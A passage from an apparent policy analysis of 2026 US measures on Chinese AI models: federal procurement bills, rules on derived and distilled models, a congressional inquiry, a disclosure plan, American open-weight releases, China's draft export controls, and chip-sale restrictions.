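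Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House on 1 October. Gottheimer had complained in June that the "purely voluntary" review in Trump's order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). The bill would stop all federal agencies, not just the Pentagon, from using or buying models made by "foreign entities of concern", Zhou reports. Agencies would have to remove such models from their systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

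In September, Reuters reported that a US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

A bill with a similar aim preceded Gottheimer and LaLota's by more than a year. In June 2025, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on China introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have made agencies get approval before using models from companies such as DeepSeek, MeriTalk reported. Gottheimer and LaLota's bill would also bar agencies from acquiring software that relies on a restricted model, so an American company that built its product on Kimi could not sell it to the government.

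### When does an American product count as Chinese?

These rules on derived models could matter more to American companies than the bans on the original Chinese models. Few federal offices need to run K3 themselves, but many buy software from companies that use models like it.

Section 1651 would settle simple cases such as a quantized copy of K3, which is still K3. Cursor's Kimi-based Composer 2 and the legal model that Harvey trained from K3 would probably count as derivatives through fine-tuning. Under H.R. 10670, the question would be whether such products "rely on" a restricted model, and the budget office would presumably have to answer that in its rules.

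Section 1651 is harder to apply to distillation, because how much learning counts as substantial is open to argument. A Kimi model reportedly helped to train Thinking Machines' Inkling. If Inkling learned "substantially" from it, the Pentagon could not use Inkling, even though an American company trained it and none of its weights came from China. The July letter had defended this kind of learning, but under section 1651 an American developer could lose its defence customers for it.

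Enforcement would also be uneven, with most of the burden falling on honest companies. Investigators can look for similarities between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. But a model trained on another model's answers has its own weights, so officials would depend mainly on the developer's records or on clues such as the wrong model name appearing in its answers.

Zhou expects a wider chilling effect, with companies that serve federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries using fewer Chinese models overall. This seems likely for smaller suppliers, since a company that sells one version of its product to the government and another to everyone else has to test and maintain both.

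### Naming the companies that use Chinese models

With companies that did no business with the government, officials and lawmakers relied on publicity. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China, opened an inquiry in 2026 into American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. DoorDash's co-founder had said that an internal system sent some tasks to Kimi.

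The lawmakers were concerned about censorship and security, but they also wanted to know whether companies were choosing Chinese models because American ones were too expensive or too restricted, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. That question is close to the Democratic senators' complaint. If they are, cheaper or more dependable American models would do more to reduce the use of Chinese models than discouraging it would, because they would address the cause.

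The inquiry cannot forbid anything, but a letter from Congress may be enough to make a company reconsider. Airbnb later responded to the publicity by stressing that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers, which kept its data separate.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office, which Kratsios heads, were discussing a way to apply the same pressure to many more companies. Three people told Reuters that the plan would require companies to state on their own websites that they used Chinese models. Reuters called this a "name and shame" campaign, but did not know whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

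Moolenaar welcomed the plan and said risks remained even when companies ran Chinese models on their own infrastructure. China's embassy said Beijing opposed politicising technology and would protect its companies' rights.

A disclosure rule would be milder than a ban and could give customers useful information. A hospital choosing software might reasonably want to know whether it depends on a model whose code may contain more flaws. But the hospital would learn little from the country of origin alone. An outdated K3 connected to Moonshot's servers and a well-tested copy running offline in Ohio carry different risks, yet both would be listed as Chinese. Customers would learn more if companies also had to disclose where a model ran and who had tested it, though that rule would shame the companies less.

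The plan as reported also left derived models unsettled. If a bank's programmers used Composer 2, it is unclear whether the bank, Cursor's owner or neither would have to mention Kimi. The proposals compare as follows:

| Measure | Whom it would affect | Models derived from Chinese ones | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton's proposal | Federal agencies and their contractors | No general rule, but he objected to Cursor's Kimi-based agent | Request to Lutnick, 29 July |
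| Section 1651 | The Pentagon | Included if "substantially derived" | Passed only by a Senate committee, mid-October |
| H.R. 10670 | All federal agencies, with exceptions | Ban on software that relies on a restricted model | Introduced 1 October |
| House inquiry | Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash | Included, as in the case of Composer 2 | Letters sent; no penalties |
| Disclosure plan | US companies that use Chinese models | Unclear | Under discussion, 18 November |

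In December, H.R. 10670 had only weeks left to pass both chambers before the Congress ended on 3 January 2027. If it did not, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### American open-weight models

Making American models more competitive was supposed to be the alternative to a ban, but there was little public sign of a government programme to do it. In August the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology that names 15 critical areas. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the 24-page strategy includes artificial intelligence and autonomy as one of these areas, with 12 subfields, but never mentions open weights.

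The AI Action Plan of 2025, by contrast, had a whole section on encouraging open models. The omission suggests that open models were not a priority for the people drafting the strategy, even though officials had been talking about the need for American ones only weeks earlier. It is not good evidence that the administration had lost interest, because the strategy is largely about military technology and warns that its lists are incomplete. Kratsios's office also still had to produce a separate AI plan.

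Companies did more than the government. Reflection AI, an American startup among the letter's first signatories, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Zhou reports that Beam was designed for coding and agents, and that it has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Stored at four bits per weight, Beam would take about 250 gigabytes, compared with 1.4 terabytes for K3, and it does less than a quarter as much computation per token as K3. Many more companies could therefore run it on their own hardware.

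Nvidia and Reflection had both promised more competition when they signed the July letter. Nvidia had already invested about $800 million in Reflection, and in October it was reportedly considering options that ranged from buying a larger stake to hiring the startup's core team. Nvidia also develops its own Nemotron models, so hiring the team would leave the United States with one fewer independent developer of open models.

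Reuters also listed Meta's Muse Glimmer among the American open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, so both Reflection and Amazon had published models within months of signing the letter.

None of this had yet changed which models developers used. The three most popular models on the OpenRouter marketplace in October were all Chinese, according to Reuters. Beam had been available for only a few weeks by then, too short a time to judge it by those figures. Ergo was still about three months behind K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison.

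Purchasing bans could help these models by giving them customers who are not allowed to buy Chinese ones. Federal agencies and defence contractors could use Beam or Nemotron if the developers had not trained them too heavily on Chinese models' outputs. A startup with no government customers would still have little reason to accept a weaker model unless it was cheaper or easier to run.

### China's draft export controls

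On 16 October China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, app or API.

The controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. K3 would presumably be exempt, and Americans who had downloaded it would not be affected. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

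Like the American framework from August, China's draft exempted models that people could already download. But the draft would also give Chinese officials a formal opportunity to delay or refuse an open model's release, which the American framework does not provide.

Under the draft, the Chinese government as well as Moonshot could stop the publication of new Kimi models, perhaps in retaliation for American sanctions, which makes the dependence that worried American critics more concrete. But a licensing process could in principle also be used to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Amodei had argued that safety testing needed to include China. The draft's stated aim of preventing misuse is compatible with such testing but does not guarantee it.

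ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The proposal did not immediately end Chinese open releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

### Huang's difficulties and the chip rules

The government's main action against Chinese AI that autumn was a Commerce Department rule on AI chip sales, issued on 16 November. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before considering public comments. The rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). ABC News said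 the aim was to restrict remote access to advanced chips and servers.

These rules follow Amodei's and Cotton's recommendations to slow the next Chinese model and leave existing ones alone. They also relate to Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot used American chips in Thailand.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had resigned that month after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person was a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and Trump claimed credit, according to *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (NPR, 2026).

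Reuters reported that the affair strengthened calls for a tougher line on China and drew attention to unpunished smuggling of Nvidia chips into the country. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smuggling was happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

The scandal was awkward for supporters of open models because Huang had become their best-known spokesman. He had publicly defended American companies' use of Chinese models, and opponents could now question his judgement about China. The scandal does not affect whether his arguments were right, and it mainly put pressure on Nvidia's chip sales. The disclosure plan emerged in the same week as the chip rule, but Reuters did not report that the scandal had led to the plan.

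### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and were due to take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

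Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their committee chairs when Republicans lose their majority, so Democrats will decide whether to continue the inquiry into Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They may well continue it, since Democrats helped introduce both the No Adversarial AI Act and H.R. 10670, and limits on government use of Chinese models have support in both parties.

The change matters more for the five senators who wrote on 3 August. With a majority, their party can hold hearings on the framework and demand documents that the White House preferred to keep private. The senators had asked for a law setting out when the government could restrict an American model and how a company could appeal. They did not say in their letter whether such a law should also cover open-weight models before release, which its drafters will have to decide.
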